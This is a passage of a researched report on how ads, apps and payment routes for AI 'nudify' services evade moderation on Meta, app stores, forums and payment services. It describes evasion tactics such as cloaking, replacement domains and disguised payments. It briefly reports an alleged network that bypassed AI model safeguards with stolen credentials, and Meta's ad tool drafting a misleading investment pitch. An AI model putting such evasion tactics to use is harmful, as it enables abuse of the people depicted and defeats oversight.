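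Meta's count was far higher than anyone else's. Its complaint alleges that the first company had placed more than 87,000 violating ads by February 2025. CNN reported, in an article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that the alleged network had at least 170 business accounts and more than 55 users, who managed over 135 Facebook pages.

### Three later audits

Meta announced new measures against nudify ads on June 11, 2025. Indicator and the American Sunlight Project, a US research group, then searched Meta's ad library for ads that had appeared since. Indicator reported in September 2025 that they found 4,215 ads for 15 nudify services, 163 of which were still running days before publication. Most of the ads led to websites, but three of the advertisers linked to apps in Apple's and Google's stores.

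Meta removed hundreds of ads and at least twenty related pages and accounts after the two groups contacted the company. While checking the removals, the groups found that the operator of one blocked website had already placed 330 more ads through other pages and accounts.

The 4,215 ads reached 359,547 people in the European Union and the United Kingdom, an average of about 85 per ad. The low average suggests that sellers spread their money over many small ads so that losing one would make little difference, but it could also mean that the ads ran mostly in other countries or that Meta stopped many of them early. Indicator scaled up the reach by population to estimate a worldwide total of more than a million, but this estimate is rough because advertisers choose which countries to target.

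In September 2026 Indicator reported that at least 11,336 ads had run since February for websites that promised to undress people in photos or put them in sexual videos. Meta had removed 85.7% of them and taken no action against the other 1,616.

At least 5,909 of the ads, or 52%, promoted domains or came from publishers that Indicator had already documented and reported to Meta. Meta replied that the findings were another case of criminals adapting their tactics to get around moderation. That may be true of the other 48%, but an ad for a web address already reported to Meta involves no new tactic, and checking the address against a list would catch it. Blocking the known domains and publishers would not have halved the number of ads, though, since some sellers would presumably have switched to new ones.

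The 210 pages in the Tech Transparency Project's audit ran about 30,800 ads for face-swap and other AI apps. Of these pages, 43 ran more than 7,600 ads for apps that the researchers had confirmed could put a woman's face on a naked or bikini-clad body or into a pornographic video. The other three quarters of the ads may also have promoted such apps, but they remain unverified because some apps had left the stores before anyone could test them. Meta had removed ads from 179 of the pages, yet at least two dozen pages kept advertising after a removal. One ran another 340 ads after Meta removed one of its ads under Meta's child exploitation rule.

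Purnell (2026) reported for Bloomberg, in *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says*, that the researchers found the ads between April and June and that Meta removed them after showing them to users. A handful of the apps had more than 2.5 million downloads combined, but nobody knows how many came from the ads.

| Who counted | Period | Ads counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
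| Indicator and American Sunlight Project | June to September 2025 | For 15 nudify services | 4,215 |
| Tech Transparency Project | April to June 2026 | For tested apps, through one reseller | More than 7,600 |
| Indicator | February to September 2026 | For websites that promise nudes | At least 11,336 |
| AI Forensics | January to November 2026 | Matching 444 connected apps | More than 84,000 |

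The rows can't be read as a trend, because each auditor counted something different. Indicator and the Tech Transparency Project searched the same library in the same months, but their results overlapped very little. Only about 40 ads in Indicator's September 2026 sample appeared, from the payer's name, to involve the reseller that the Tech Transparency Project was investigating.

Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate the size of animal populations. If two searches are independent, the total is roughly the first count times the second, divided by the number found in both. That formula gives a meaningless total here, about 2.2 million ads (11,336 × 7,600 / 40), because one group looked for websites and the other for apps from a single agency, so there was little chance of finding the same ads. Two auditors could get a usable estimate by agreeing on a definition and a period and then searching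 separately.

### Pages, domains and payers that sellers discard

Meta requires every advertiser to have a Facebook page, but an empty page under an invented name is enough. The Tech Transparency Project's September 2026 audit, *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, found two pages, one a clone of the other, that ran the same ad on the same days. It also found several pages with different names but the same profile photo of three women shopping.

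Reviewing a page with no posts or followers by itself doesn't help much, because an honest business that opened last week may look the same. The evidence comes from repetition across pages. Outsiders can compare photos, wording and link destinations, and Meta can also see who manages each page. Grouping the CrushAI network's 135 pages by the users who ran them would have left about 55 suspects to investigate.

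Replacement domains work against any screener that relies on a list of blocked addresses. The dates Bellingcat found suggest that CrushAI's seller had a stock of addresses before the autumn 2024 ads began, so each block cost it only one registration fee. Copying the site to a new address also copies its layout and analytics tag, which a platform could compare with those of sites it has already blocked. Cloaking would defeat this comparison, because the server would send the platform's crawler a different page.

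The payer name in an ad's record should identify the seller, but Indicator and the American Sunlight Project found payers named "ddd" and "111" on ads in the European Union, which suggests that Meta accepted whatever the advertiser typed. The names on ads shown in Singapore and Taiwan were more accurate, probably because both governments require Meta to verify advertisers.

Payer searches therefore miss the more careful sellers. The July 2026 network was found because its entries named a real agency, and an advertiser who types three random letters avoids that search. Nonsense entries could still help a screener, because an honest company has little reason to give its name as "111". Checking the payer field against a company register would catch many such entries before the ad ran.

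Some sellers keep nudity out of their ads, as Meta has acknowledged. Others, Indicator reported in June 2025, put a few nude frames inside a longer video, where software trained to recognise sexual content is more likely to miss them. CrushAI's app store listings offered a "comprehensive emotional support and communication experience", while its ads showed women's clothes being erased. Anyone who saw both would have noticed the problem, but the listings and the ads went to different reviewers.

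### Explicit ads that ran anyway

Many of the ads in these audits weren't disguised. At the end of September 2025, Indicator identified over 1,000 ads for nudify services and more than 2,000 for AI girlfriend apps that broke Meta's rules, some of them showing bare breasts and simulated sex. Meta removed the ads and disabled the accounts after Indicator pointed them out. In the July 2026 audit, 160 of the 210 pages had ads showing women undressing or simulating sex, AI-generated kissing, or text promoting "adult" apps.

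One possible explanation is volume. If sellers submit explicit ads in enormous numbers, even a screener that catches 99% of them will let many through. Because auditors find only the ads that got through, the library would make this screener look much worse than it is.

The Tech Transparency Project's September 2026 audit found 332 ads with apparent child sexual abuse imagery that had passed review, 298 of which led to apps that generate images or video. San Francisco City Attorney Chiu told Meta in a letter, *Advertisements Containing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026), that his office had independently reviewed many of the ads, so the finding does not rest on one group's judgement.

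The researchers used Meta's reporting tool to report 129 of these ads while the ads were running. Meta took at least a week to answer. It replied that 73 did not break its advertising standards and that the other 56 were already gone. It removed one ad and told the researchers that an identical one was acceptable. Meta was answering reports about particular ads whose content was in plain view, so neither the number of submissions nor any disguise can account for those replies.

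Within hours of receiving the findings directly, Meta removed all 149 ads that were still in the library. It could evidently recognise the material, so the failure seems to lie in how it handled ordinary reports. Meta had said that many ads in an earlier batch of 53 predated new AI technology for blocking such ads at upload, but the Tech Transparency Project found hundreds more that ran after that batch.

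404 Media describes a related comparison by AI Forensics, in which Meta promptly removed nude images posted from an ordinary account but not the same images uploaded as ads. 404 Media concluded that Meta applies a looser standard when it is being paid. Meta may instead screen ads and posts with separate systems, and have set a higher threshold for blocking ads because a wrongly blocked ad costs it a sale. The effect on users would be the same, but the second problem is much easier to fix. The delay in acting on flags that Reuters described may also have helped the reseller's ads, but it would not explain the CrushAI ads, which came from the seller's own network of accounts.

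### What the library leaves out

Audits give minimum counts, and CrushAI is a rare case in which an outside count can be compared with the platform's own. 404 Media found more than 5,000 ads for three domains. Meta counted more than 87,000 in its complaint, which covers the seller's whole network to February 2025. The other domains and extra weeks explain some of the difference, but 404 Media still found only a small fraction of the campaign's ads.

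In November 2026, AI Forensics reported far more ads than Meta did. It linked more than 84,000 ads to the 444 apps it examined, while Meta told WIRED it had identified about 3,000 ads connected to the more than 400 domains the magazine had sent it, and had already removed most of them. The senators who wrote to Meta asked why its figure was so much lower. Both counts could be accurate, because an ad that links straight to an app store may contain none of the domains WIRED sent.

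Meta counted 3,000 ads but also reported taking action against 11,600 advertising accounts linked to the same domains, nearly four accounts per ad. Most of the accounts may have been spares or have advertised something else. Otherwise, the ad count is too narrow. WIRED tied the network to a company that Meta said it had banned from advertising in 2025.

Meta's retention rules limit what an audit of its ad library can cover. The library keeps ads that ran in the European Union or the United Kingdom for a year, but most ads that ran only in the United States disappear as soon as they finish running. Of the 332 ads in the September audit, 262 ran in the United States, and the researchers could study them afterwards only because most had also run in Europe. An auditor who searched a week after a US-only campaign ended would find almost none of its ads.

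Reach is also available only for some regions, and spending only for some kinds of ad. Spending was public for the scam ads in the political category that the Tech Transparency Project examined in 2025. It found 63 advertisers who had spent $49 million on about 150,600 ads, or roughly $325 per ad. Nobody outside Meta can calculate this figure for nudify ads. Even a rough estimate would help, because a seller who pays $10 per ad can afford to lose far more ads than one who pays $325.

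Removal notices also provide limited information. As in the July 2026 case, they usually don't show whether Meta removed an ad before it had finished running. That timing affects how many people see the ad. When the Tech Transparency Project reported one ad on the day it started, it had reached four people in the European Union, and it reached another 330 before Meta removed it. The stated reasons for removal can also be wrong. For 113 of the 332 ads, Meta's notices cited rules about adult content or gave a generic reason, and Meta changed the reason to child exploitation only after the researchers pointed this out. The reporting tool works only for ads that are still running, so nobody can use it to report an archived ad.

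Auditors could save the search results every day. They would then know to within a day when Meta removed each ad, and they would have their own record of American ads that later disappear.

### The searches that Meta cleaned in Japan

All these audits depend on the library returning a representative sample of ads. Reuters obtained internal documents showing that Meta had tried to influence what regulators would find there. In 2024, Japanese regulators were searching the library to judge how well Meta was dealing with scam ads, and Meta feared that Japan would require it to verify every advertiser. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users searched for most, ran those searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent from the library and from Facebook and Instagram.

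A later memo recorded fewer than 100 such ads in a week and none in the last four days of the effort. The documents describe the aim as making problem ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Japan did not impose the verification rule. Meta added the method to a plan for other markets, including the United States and Europe, and compiled lists of the words regulators in each country might search for. It also made the library show only active ads by default, and made its systems recheck every ad that a new search returned.

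Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, told Reuters that this was not misleading, because the company was removing the ads from its systems altogether. He said staff check the library regularly because fewer scam ads there means fewer on the platform.

A deleted ad stops doing harm, but a cleaner search result is good evidence of a cleaner platform only if the deleted ads are typical of the rest. If 10,000 scam ads are running and 1,000 of them match the words regulators search for, deleting those 1,000 reduces the total by 10% and the regulators' count by 100%.

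The documents concern scam ads, and Reuters did not report that Meta had cleaned up search results for nudify ads. But the automatic recheck applied to whatever a search returned. If it still operates, an auditor's search can trigger removals, and Meta could have taken down some of the ads in Indicator's 85.7% because Indicator had searched for them. Audits would be harder to anticipate if auditors searched by destination or payer as well as by keyword and did not publish their search terms.

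### The missing total

Indicator's September 2026 audit covered 11,336 ads in Meta's ad library, but the library doesn't show how many others Meta blocked before they ran. If Meta blocked 1,000, then 92% of the ads that sellers submitted got through. If it blocked 1,000,000, only 1.1% did. The 85.7% removal rate can't show what share got through, because it covers only ads that had already passed the first check.

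In their November 2026 letter, the senators asked Meta to say by December 9 how many ads for such services it had rejected, removed or restricted in each year since 2022, and how often it had acted before anyone reported the ad. Even complete figures could be misleading, because sellers can resubmit rejected ads. If a seller uploads the same ad 50 times and Meta rejects 49 copies, Meta can truthfully report that it blocked 98% of them even though the ad still runs.

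## Studies of app stores, forums and payment services

Meta's ad library covers only one of the ways people find nudify apps. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) estimates how visitors reached the ten most popular nudify websites between December 2025 and February 2026.

| How visitors arrived | Visits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 84.5 million | 52.5% |
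| Unpaid search results | 40.3 million | 25.0% |
| Links on other websites | 26.0 million | 16.1% |
| Social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% |
| Display ads | 4.4 million | 2.7% |

A visit counts as direct when the browser reports no previous page. The direct row therefore includes both returning customers and people who tapped a link in a private message, and it doesn't show how the returning customers first heard of the site. The social media row may include some visits from ads on Facebook and Instagram. Even so, the table fits Indicator's report that the most popular services depend on ads much less than CrushAI did.

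A seller who can't buy ads can list an app in a store, reward customers for posting links, or wait for people to find the tool by searching. Apple and Google review apps before listing them, volunteer moderators read forum posts, and payment companies check the businesses they collect money for, but each sees only part of the seller's business.

### Nudify apps in the Apple and Google stores

The Tech Transparency Project tested Apple's and Google's app stores twice in 2026. In January its researchers searched for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and tried dozens of the top results, plus dozens more apps from a list that CNBC had shared with them. They used AI-generated photos of women who don't exist. They asked apps that edited images or made videos to undress a clothed woman, and they tried to use face-swapping apps to put her face on a nude body. They found 64 apps that would show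 a woman nude or barely dressed, with 55 in Google's store, 47 in Apple's and 38 in both.

The analytics company AppMagic put the apps' combined downloads at more than 705 million and their revenue at $117 million. Much of both may be unrelated to nudity. One of the apps, with more than 10 million downloads, also makes talking avatars and lip-sync videos, and outsiders can't know how many of its users have used it to undress anyone. Apple and Google keep up to 30% of in-app sales, whichever function people pay for. After seeing the list, Apple removed 27 apps and Google removed 31 by the researchers' count, a little over half of those listed in each store.

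The April follow-up, the Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, measured how easily an ordinary search turns up such apps. Using new accounts, the researchers typed seven search terms into each store and tested the first ten apps for each term, including sponsored ones. Of the 46 different apps from Apple's store, 18 (39%) could undress women, as could 20 of the 49 (41%) from Google's. In three of the Apple searches, the top result was an ad for such an app. Apple sells and places those ads itself, so it had approved both the app and its advertising.

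Some of these apps were barely disguised. In two searches, Google's store displayed a row of dozens of sponsored apps, many of them openly pornographic. One app had a template for taking the clothes off "a real person". Neither Apple nor Google answered the researchers' questions about how such apps get through review. Apple removed 15 apps. Google removed seven and said it had suspended many of those identified and was still taking action.

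By the April tests, three of the January apps had adjusted to enforcement by refusing to make nudes, but they would still put a woman in a bikini. The researchers kept counting them, because Google bans apps that degrade or objectify people. The developer of another app replied that swimwear is not sexual content under any standard definition. A reviewer who agreed with that developer would record the three changes as successes.

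In March 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could still easily find nudify apps by searching both stores. By June the same search terms no longer brought them up, and the institute concluded that both stores had acted. But harmful apps can remain in a store even when such searches don't find them. The face-swap app whose ads the Tech Transparency Project traced in July was in Google's store until late that month.

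### What a reviewer can't learn from a listing

Both stores base an app's age rating on information that the developer submits. A developer may be able to answer honestly that an app contains no nudity, because the app creates the nudity only after a customer uploads a photo. In the April tests, 31 of the apps that could undress women were rated suitable for minors. Google said that the International Age Rating Coalition, not Google, sets the ratings in its store.

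One dressing-up app from the January tests, rated for all ages, had more than 10 million downloads. When the researchers asked it for a nude torso, it blurred the result and displayed a warning about adult content, but let them tap to see the picture anyway. The developer agreed that the app should not do this and released a fix for Android phones. The app's own filter had detected the nudity, so a store reviewer who tried the same request would have seen the problem at once.

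Daffalla and colleagues checked whether a reviewer could have predicted the results of their face-swap tests from an app's text, without running the app. They coded the apps' descriptions, terms of service and privacy policies, partly by hand and partly with a language model, and compared the model's answers with their own. The table shows some of the counts for the 109 apps that made a nude image in every test and the 30 that refused every time.

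| | Made nudes every time (109 apps) | Refused every time (30 apps) |
|---|---|---|
| Has terms of service | 71% | 60% |
| Terms forbid explicit content | 33% | 37% |
| Terms require consent of people shown | 25% | 23% |
| Customer must pay to swap faces | 56% | 30% |

None of the differences in the terms of service was statistically significant. Developers who forbid explicit images are about as likely as others to sell an app that makes them, perhaps because developers copy standard legal text. Flagging every app that charges for face swaps would also be a poor screening rule, although charging looks more informative than the terms of service. The rule would catch 61 of the 109 unsafe apps, and 78% of the flagged apps would be unsafe, compared with 70% of all 155 apps tested.

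Running the app works better, but a quick test can still miss the problem. Sixteen apps accepted only some of the four test pairs, and half of these accepted only images of people with dark skin. A reviewer who tested only an image of a light-skinned woman would have cleared 12 of the 16. Google requires apps with generative AI to block prohibited content and Apple has no equivalent rule, which may explain Google's lower rate of unsafe apps.

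Some sellers advertise the abusive use where store reviewers don't look, as CrushAI did. 404 Media's *Apple's Huge "Dual Use" Face Swap App Problem Is Not Going Away* describes face-swap apps that appear harmless in Apple's store but promote their ability to make nude images on platforms Apple doesn't control. Indicator reported that one AI companion app with more than 10 million downloads from Google's store promoted itself on Meta as a way to build girlfriends who look like "a friend, colleague, or ex". Store reviewers could find such cases by searching Meta's ad library for ads that link to a store listing.

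Other developers may not have checked what their apps could produce. One app in the April tests sent its customers' requests to xAI's Grok model. Its developer told the Tech Transparency Project that they were surprised the model would make such pictures. The developer tightened the settings, renamed the app and raised its age rating from 16 to 18. A review of the developer's intentions would not have caught this app, but xAI could have refused such requests from every app that uses its model.

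### Customers who advertise

Sellers can promote an app on a forum without an ad account, and often without disguising it. Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, studied six Reddit communities devoted to AI-generated sexual content. They collected 78,308 posts and comments made by 17,386 users between June and November 2025. After reading 400 submissions that contained links, they listed 54 commercial nudify apps and searched the whole collection for them.

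The search found 3,683 submissions naming at least one of the apps, or 4.7% of the total. The researchers read 400 of the matches and found one mistake, so precision was 99.8%. Recall is unknown, because the search would miss any app that wasn't on the list. Matches made up 41.5% of submissions in one community with fewer than 1,000 submissions, and 2.4% in the largest community, which had more than 1,000 matches. These rates can't be applied to Reddit as a whole, because the researchers chose the communities by subject.

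Of the 17,386 users, 1,543 named an app, and 1,021 of those posted a referral link at least once. A referral link contains a code that identifies the person who shared it, and when somebody signs up or pays through the link, the app rewards the sharer, usually with credits for making more images. One app offered two free credits whenever a friend bought some. A customer who runs out of credits can therefore advertise the app instead of paying, and the seller spends almost nothing on the promotion.

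Some nudify sites pay people money to promote them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found affiliate or referral pages on at least 12 of the 181 sites it surveyed. One site claims to have paid more than $2.6 million in commissions, at up to 40% of each sale. If that is true, affiliates brought in at least $6.5 million in sales, but the site has a reason to exaggerate because it is trying to recruit more of them.

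Referral rewards make account bans much less useful. CrushAI's ads came from a network run by a limited group of users, but the Reddit promotion came from more than a thousand people, who posted referral links 2.4 times each on average. Many of them were presumably real customers, so a check for fake accounts would not flag them. Even the ten most active posted links on fewer than 15 days, and none of those ten had been banned from the communities where they posted.

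Referral links are easier to detect than the people who post them, because promoters lose their reward if they remove the referral code, and they post where other promoters already have. Of the 2,091 replies to the ten most-answered referral posts, 1,026 contained links to commercial apps. One post from July attracted about 380 replies with referrals over the following four months. Some users replied up to ten times in quick succession, which made the researchers suspect automated accounts. A moderator who found that post could have removed hundreds of ads at once.

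Medeiros and colleagues also found that one app was mentioned most until October 2025, when its owner changed the terms to let the company end its rewards and remove credits from users' accounts. Mentions then fell sharply, and most of the later ones were complaints about missing credits. The timing supports the idea that people had been promoting the app for the rewards. But this is a single case, some users moved to other apps, and the seller made the change itself, so it is weak evidence about whether a platform could force the same result.

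Blocking links to two sites could have removed most of the direct links to commercial nudify sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found on X. Of the 5,745 links it found, 4,694 (82%) led to those two sites. One of the two had at least five coordinated accounts, which published more than 1,131 promotional posts in about three months. YouTube sent about 1.8 million visitors to the ten largest sites, more than any other social platform, and the institute found videos there that explained how to get discount codes. Both companies have rules against harmful links, and they could have enforced them against such well-known sites without judging ambiguous images.

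### Open advertising in closed markets

Commercial sellers have little reason to move to forums that barely moderate. Medeiros and colleagues collected 282,154 comments from a recurring thread on 4chan, an anonymous forum, devoted to making sexual images of real people. Only 284 mentioned a commercial nudify product, and 30% of the reactions to links for such products were negative. About three quarters of users' requests for tools or other resources were for things that would let them make the images themselves, such as free models. People who will pay for an easy app are on mainstream platforms, where sellers have to hide what the app does.

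Sellers of chatbots for fraud or malware find their buyers on underground forums and in private channels, where a plain description of the crime helps to sell the product. An ad reviewer could easily classify these posts, but it is difficult to get access to them and then find out what is really for sale. Trend Micro found that most of these sellers resell access to commercial models, so they also have to hide from the companies that run those models.

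Some links are disguised even in closed groups. The Decoder describes an AI Forensics analysis of nearly 2.8 million messages from 16 Italian and Spanish Telegram groups and channels that share intimate images without consent. Members posted redirect links that hid their destinations. About 50% of these links led to AI girlfriend generators and 19% to nudify bots. Members were unlikely to object to either destination, so the redirects may have been meant to get past Telegram's filters or to track commissions.

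In a lawsuit made public in January 2025, Microsoft alleged that an international network had used stolen customer credentials to reach AI models on its cloud service, bypassed the safeguards, and resold the access. Some of the buyers made sexual images of celebrities. In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

Checking customers' identities would not have stopped this, because the accounts belonged to genuine customers. The evidence was in how people used the accounts. An account that has summarised invoices for a year and suddenly produces hundreds of celebrity pictures is suspicious whoever owns it. The rented advertiser accounts that Dekker described pose the same problem for ad review.

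### Payments that look like other purchases

Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) traced four connected nudify sites that had used, or tried to use, more than a dozen payment services. Most mainstream payment companies ban payments for this kind of service, so the sites disguised many of them. On a large marketplace for video games, buyers paid for what appeared to be game content and received credits for making nude images. Another payment page looked like the site of a computer repair business.

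The marketplace told Bellingcat that only verified businesses can sell there and that it audits them regularly. One of the accounts involved had thousands of positive reviews, some of which may have been sincere, since buyers of the credits got what they wanted. Once Bellingcat presented its evidence, the marketplace suspended the sellers and reported them to the authorities, and several other companies closed accounts or pages. The companies recognised the violation quickly when someone who had acted as a customer described it.

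Automated checks at the payment company have access mainly to the business's name, the stated goods and the payment amounts. CrushAI's payment records would resemble those of many legitimate subscription apps. Bellingcat found a trademark application for the Crushmate name that included a screenshot of an ordinary card-payment account with 4,563 successful payments. All the visible ones were for $9.99, the price of a week's subscription. If the rest were the same, the app had earned about $45,600 by August 2024, before the earliest known ads in the campaign that 404 Media reported.

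The logos on a payment page do not reliably show who handles the money. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue scanned the 181 sites in its study automatically and found the names of well-known card and payment companies on many of them, then examined 28 sites by hand. Some sites that accepted cards routed payments through a cryptocurrency intermediary, so the buyer saw a normal card form while the seller received cryptocurrency. The scan found references to cryptocurrency on only 24 sites, which the institute considers an undercount because some intermediaries create a new receiving address for each sale.

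At least four of the 28 sites also accepted a messaging app's internal currency, which people can buy through Apple's or Google's store. Both companies ban nudify apps, but they can still process payments for currency that is then spent on one. Apple and Google see a customer buying credit for a popular messaging app, and only the messaging company can see how the credit is spent. To detect the sale, the companies would have to share information or one of them would have to make a test purchase.

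### The suppliers that sellers have in common

Ding and colleagues mapped the trade using more than a hundred sources, and included a type of technology only if several concrete sources documented its part in it. They grouped the 11 types into five roles.

| Role | Types of technology |
|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets, AI models, apps and sites that run the models |
| Distribution | Channels for sharing the images |
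| Discovery | Deepfake communities, search engines, ad platforms, app stores |
| Infrastructure | Developer platforms, critical service providers |
| Payment | Payment processors |

The map doesn't measure how much sellers rely on each type, but the roles suggest where they have the least choice. Customers can find a commercial seller in four ways, and it can lose one without closing, but it can't operate without a model, somewhere to run its site, and a way to collect money. The model may be the hardest of these to withhold, because many nudify tools run on models that anyone can download, so no company can cut them off.

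Hosting is more concentrated. Of the 181 sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue studied, 104 use one content-delivery company, which speeds up sites and protects them from attack, and 28 use another, for a combined 73%. Indicator examined the source code of 85 nudify sites and found that two large companies, though not the same two, appeared to provide hosting or delivery for 73% of them. Of those 85 sites, 53 let customers sign in with a Google account.

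This concentration helps after a nudify site has been detected, because one company can then cut off many sites. It doesn't help anybody detect the sites, since the same companies serve huge numbers of ordinary ones. Google is better placed than most because a site has to register with it to offer the sign-in button. The institute warns that sellers can move quickly to another provider, and two of the four sites that Bellingcat traced swapped many of their payment options in and out over weeks and months. Jarvis, in *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns*, attributes the same resilience to backup websites, referral networks and several payment routes.

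There are also fewer sellers than web addresses. Registration records don't show the owner of 144 of the 181 sites, but many sites have other details in common. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found at least 12 groups of web addresses that shared a browser-tab icon among the 28 sites it examined by hand, as well as matching contact emails and network addresses. One site's pricing page led to another site. A hosting or payment company that finds one nudify site could check its other customers for the same icon, email address or bank details, and close the whole group before the operator can move it.

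## Test purchases and internal documents on how ads are approved

Ad libraries, store searches and payment records mostly show tools that have already reached the public, and reveal little about what happens to a submitted ad before it runs. Outsiders have learned about this stage by submitting ads that break the rules and watching what the platform does, and from internal Meta documents that Reuters obtained.

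### A reporter buys banned ads

The most complete test came from a Reuters reporter, Horwitz (2025), who also gave a first-person account in Nation's *How Meta's 'Trusted Experts' helped me run scam ads on Facebook*. In November 2025 he made ads that showed cash raining down on a man at his computer and asked viewers whether they wanted a 10% return every week. That return compounds to more than 14,000% a year, and Meta bans ads for get-rich-quick schemes.

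Horwitz contacted three agencies that sell access to Meta ad accounts. Two were Meta "Badged Partners," which Meta's public directory described as trusted experts. All three asked whether he meant to follow Meta's rules. When he said no and showed them his ad, they charged him a slightly higher commission. Each account cost $30 or less to set up and was ready within hours. Two of the accounts belonged to large Chinese resellers. Meta forbids those companies to work with agencies outside China, but two of the three agencies were in Vietnam and Estonia.

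About 20 minutes after Horwitz submitted the ads, their status began to change from "In Review" to "Active". They ran for a week, reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, and drew more than three dozen inquiries. Horwitz told those who inquired that he was a reporter. He had planned to spend about $300, or roughly $8 per inquiry. At that rate, replacing a lost account every week would add only about 10% to a seller's costs.

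In an early test without such an agency, Meta's systems shut his ads down. This one comparison suggests that the agency account made the difference. Meta's software may have failed to detect the agency ads, or it may have flagged them and left them running until a person could review them, which is how Meta treats ads from its main Chinese resellers. An advertiser can't tell which happened, but the early test makes the second explanation more likely.

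In some ways these ads were easy to catch, because Horwitz used his own name and a flimsy website and didn't cloak. But his lawyers had cleared the wording, and he limited it to the question about returns, so the ads may have looked milder than a real fraudster's.

Meta's own ad-writing tool then suggested ten variants of the ads. One turned a question about returns into a promise of steady weekly income from a "proven system" for people tired of living paycheck to paycheck. Horwitz rejected the variants because Reuters does not let its reporters make false statements. A model that can write that pitch could presumably also flag it. After Reuters presented its evidence, Meta deleted the partner directory and said it was reviewing the programme.

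### Test ads that never ran

Watchdogs usually submit ads, wait for the platform's decision, and cancel the ads before anyone sees them. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings* describes this procedure for a 2022 test with the campaign group Global Witness. New York University's ethics board reviewed the protocol and decided it did not count as research on human subjects. Cancelling the ads protects the public but limits the tests to the first round of ad review.

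In January 2024, researchers for the Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Approves Harmful Teen Ads with Images from its Own AI Tool* used Meta's image generator to make seven ads aimed at Americans aged 13 to 17. The subjects included pill parties, anorexia, vaping and gambling. Facebook approved all seven in under five minutes, and approved them again when the researchers resubmitted them twice over the following week.

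Facebook rejected the first versions of two of these ads. It approved one of them, about alcohol, after the researchers changed a single word, and the next day it approved the original wording. A screener that compared new ads with recently rejected ones would have caught both resubmissions.

The group had run a similar test in 2021. According to Tech Transparency Project's *Facebook's Repeat Fail on Harmful Teen Ads*, Facebook approved six harmful ads in May of that year, said it was investigating, and approved the same six in September. Between the two tests, Facebook had stopped letting advertisers target teenagers by their interests. The researchers could no longer choose a narrow group, so the potential audience for an ad about pills grew from about 340,000 teenagers to as many as 9.1 million.

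Global Witness' *TikTok performed worst in new test of social media platforms' ability* (2024) covers 16 ads aimed at Ireland, with false voting information and calls for force against immigrant voters. TikTok approved all 16. TikTok told Global Witness that its software had correctly identified them, but a human moderator had then approved them by mistake.

Shortly before Germany's election in February 2025, the consumer organisation Ekō submitted ten hate-speech ads to Meta and to X. Their AI-generated images included burning synagogues and the inside of a gas chamber, according to heise online's *Before the election*. The Algemeiner's *X, Meta Approved Antisemitic and Anti-Muslim Ads Targeting German Voters Before Election* (2025) reports that Meta rejected five, but only because they might count as political ads. An advertiser with permission to run political ads might have got those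 five through too. Meta replied that none of the ads ran and that its systems had disabled the advertiser's page before the company knew about the research.

The table also includes a test of four ads before Britain's 2024 election (Global Witness, 2024) and a test of eight ads in October 2024 (Fortune, 2024).

| Test | Platform | Submitted | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful ads for teenagers, US, January 2024 | Facebook | 7 | 7 |
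| Election falsehoods, Ireland, June 2024 | TikTok | 16 | 16 |
| | YouTube | 16 | 2 |
| | X | 16 | 0 |
| Election falsehoods, Britain, 2024 | TikTok | 4 | 0 |
| | YouTube | 4 | 0 |
| Election falsehoods, US, October 2024 | TikTok | 8 | 4 |
| | Facebook | 8 | 1 |
| Hate speech, Germany, February 2025 | Meta | 10 | 5 |
| | X | 10 | 10 |

Meta called the October 2024 test "extremely limited in scope". Facebook had made a similar objection two years earlier, adding that it also checks ads after they go live, according to Fortune (2022). The objection is partly right. A platform that approved half of all such ads would reject all four ads in a test about one time in sixteen, so the British result proves little. If TikTok and Facebook were equally strict, chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as the one in October 2024 more than a quarter of the time.

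The Irish result for TikTok looks much firmer, because a platform that approved 80% of such ads would approve 16 in a row only about 3% of the time. But that calculation assumes the ads were reviewed independently. If one moderator approved all 16, the result is closer to a single mistake than to 16 separate ones.

A single approval is enough to show that a blatant ad can pass the first check, but these tests are poor evidence for ranking platforms. X rejected all 16 ads in a June 2024 test and approved all ten in a test the following February, but the content and country were different. Global Witness found stricter enforcement in Europe and the United States than in Africa, Asia and South America, and some of the tests it compared were close in time. In 2022, YouTube approved a full set of false election ads in Brazil but stopped them in a parallel test in the United States.

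None of these groups submitted ads for nudify apps. The closest test was AI Forensics' comparison of nude images uploaded as posts and as ads. Researchers could test nudify ads directly without a nude picture or a real app, because Meta's rule covers merely offering the service. They could submit the same ads from new, established and reseller accounts. About 40 ads from each type of account would usually be enough to distinguish an approval rate of 20% from one of 50%.

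### The documents and the dispute over them

Horwitz and his colleague Engen Tham reported on the internal documents in November and December 2025. Staff in Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety teams, among others, wrote them over about four years. Only the passages Reuters quoted are public. Stone, the Meta spokesperson, said the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams", though he mostly disputed what particular figures meant.

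In late 2024, Meta projected that 10.1% of its revenue that year, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone called this estimate "rough and overly-inclusive," saying it also counted many legitimate ads. He said the true figure was lower but would not give it.

Several governments have since sued. Santa Clara County's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) repeats many of the Reuters findings, as does the Rhode Island suit described in Stanciuc's *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (2026). Both suits draw on the Reuters stories, so they don't independently confirm them. Meta says the county's claim relies on reporting that "distorts our motives", according to the Miami Herald's *California county sues Meta over scam ads*. MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) quotes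 a filing in which Meta argued that its terms don't promise to shield users from all misleading content, which it said would be impossible. If any of these cases goes far enough, the court could order Meta to hand over the full documents.

### What a 95% threshold implies

According to the documents, Meta bans an advertiser only if its software estimates at least a 95% chance that the advertiser is committing fraud. Meta may well remove a single ad on weaker evidence.

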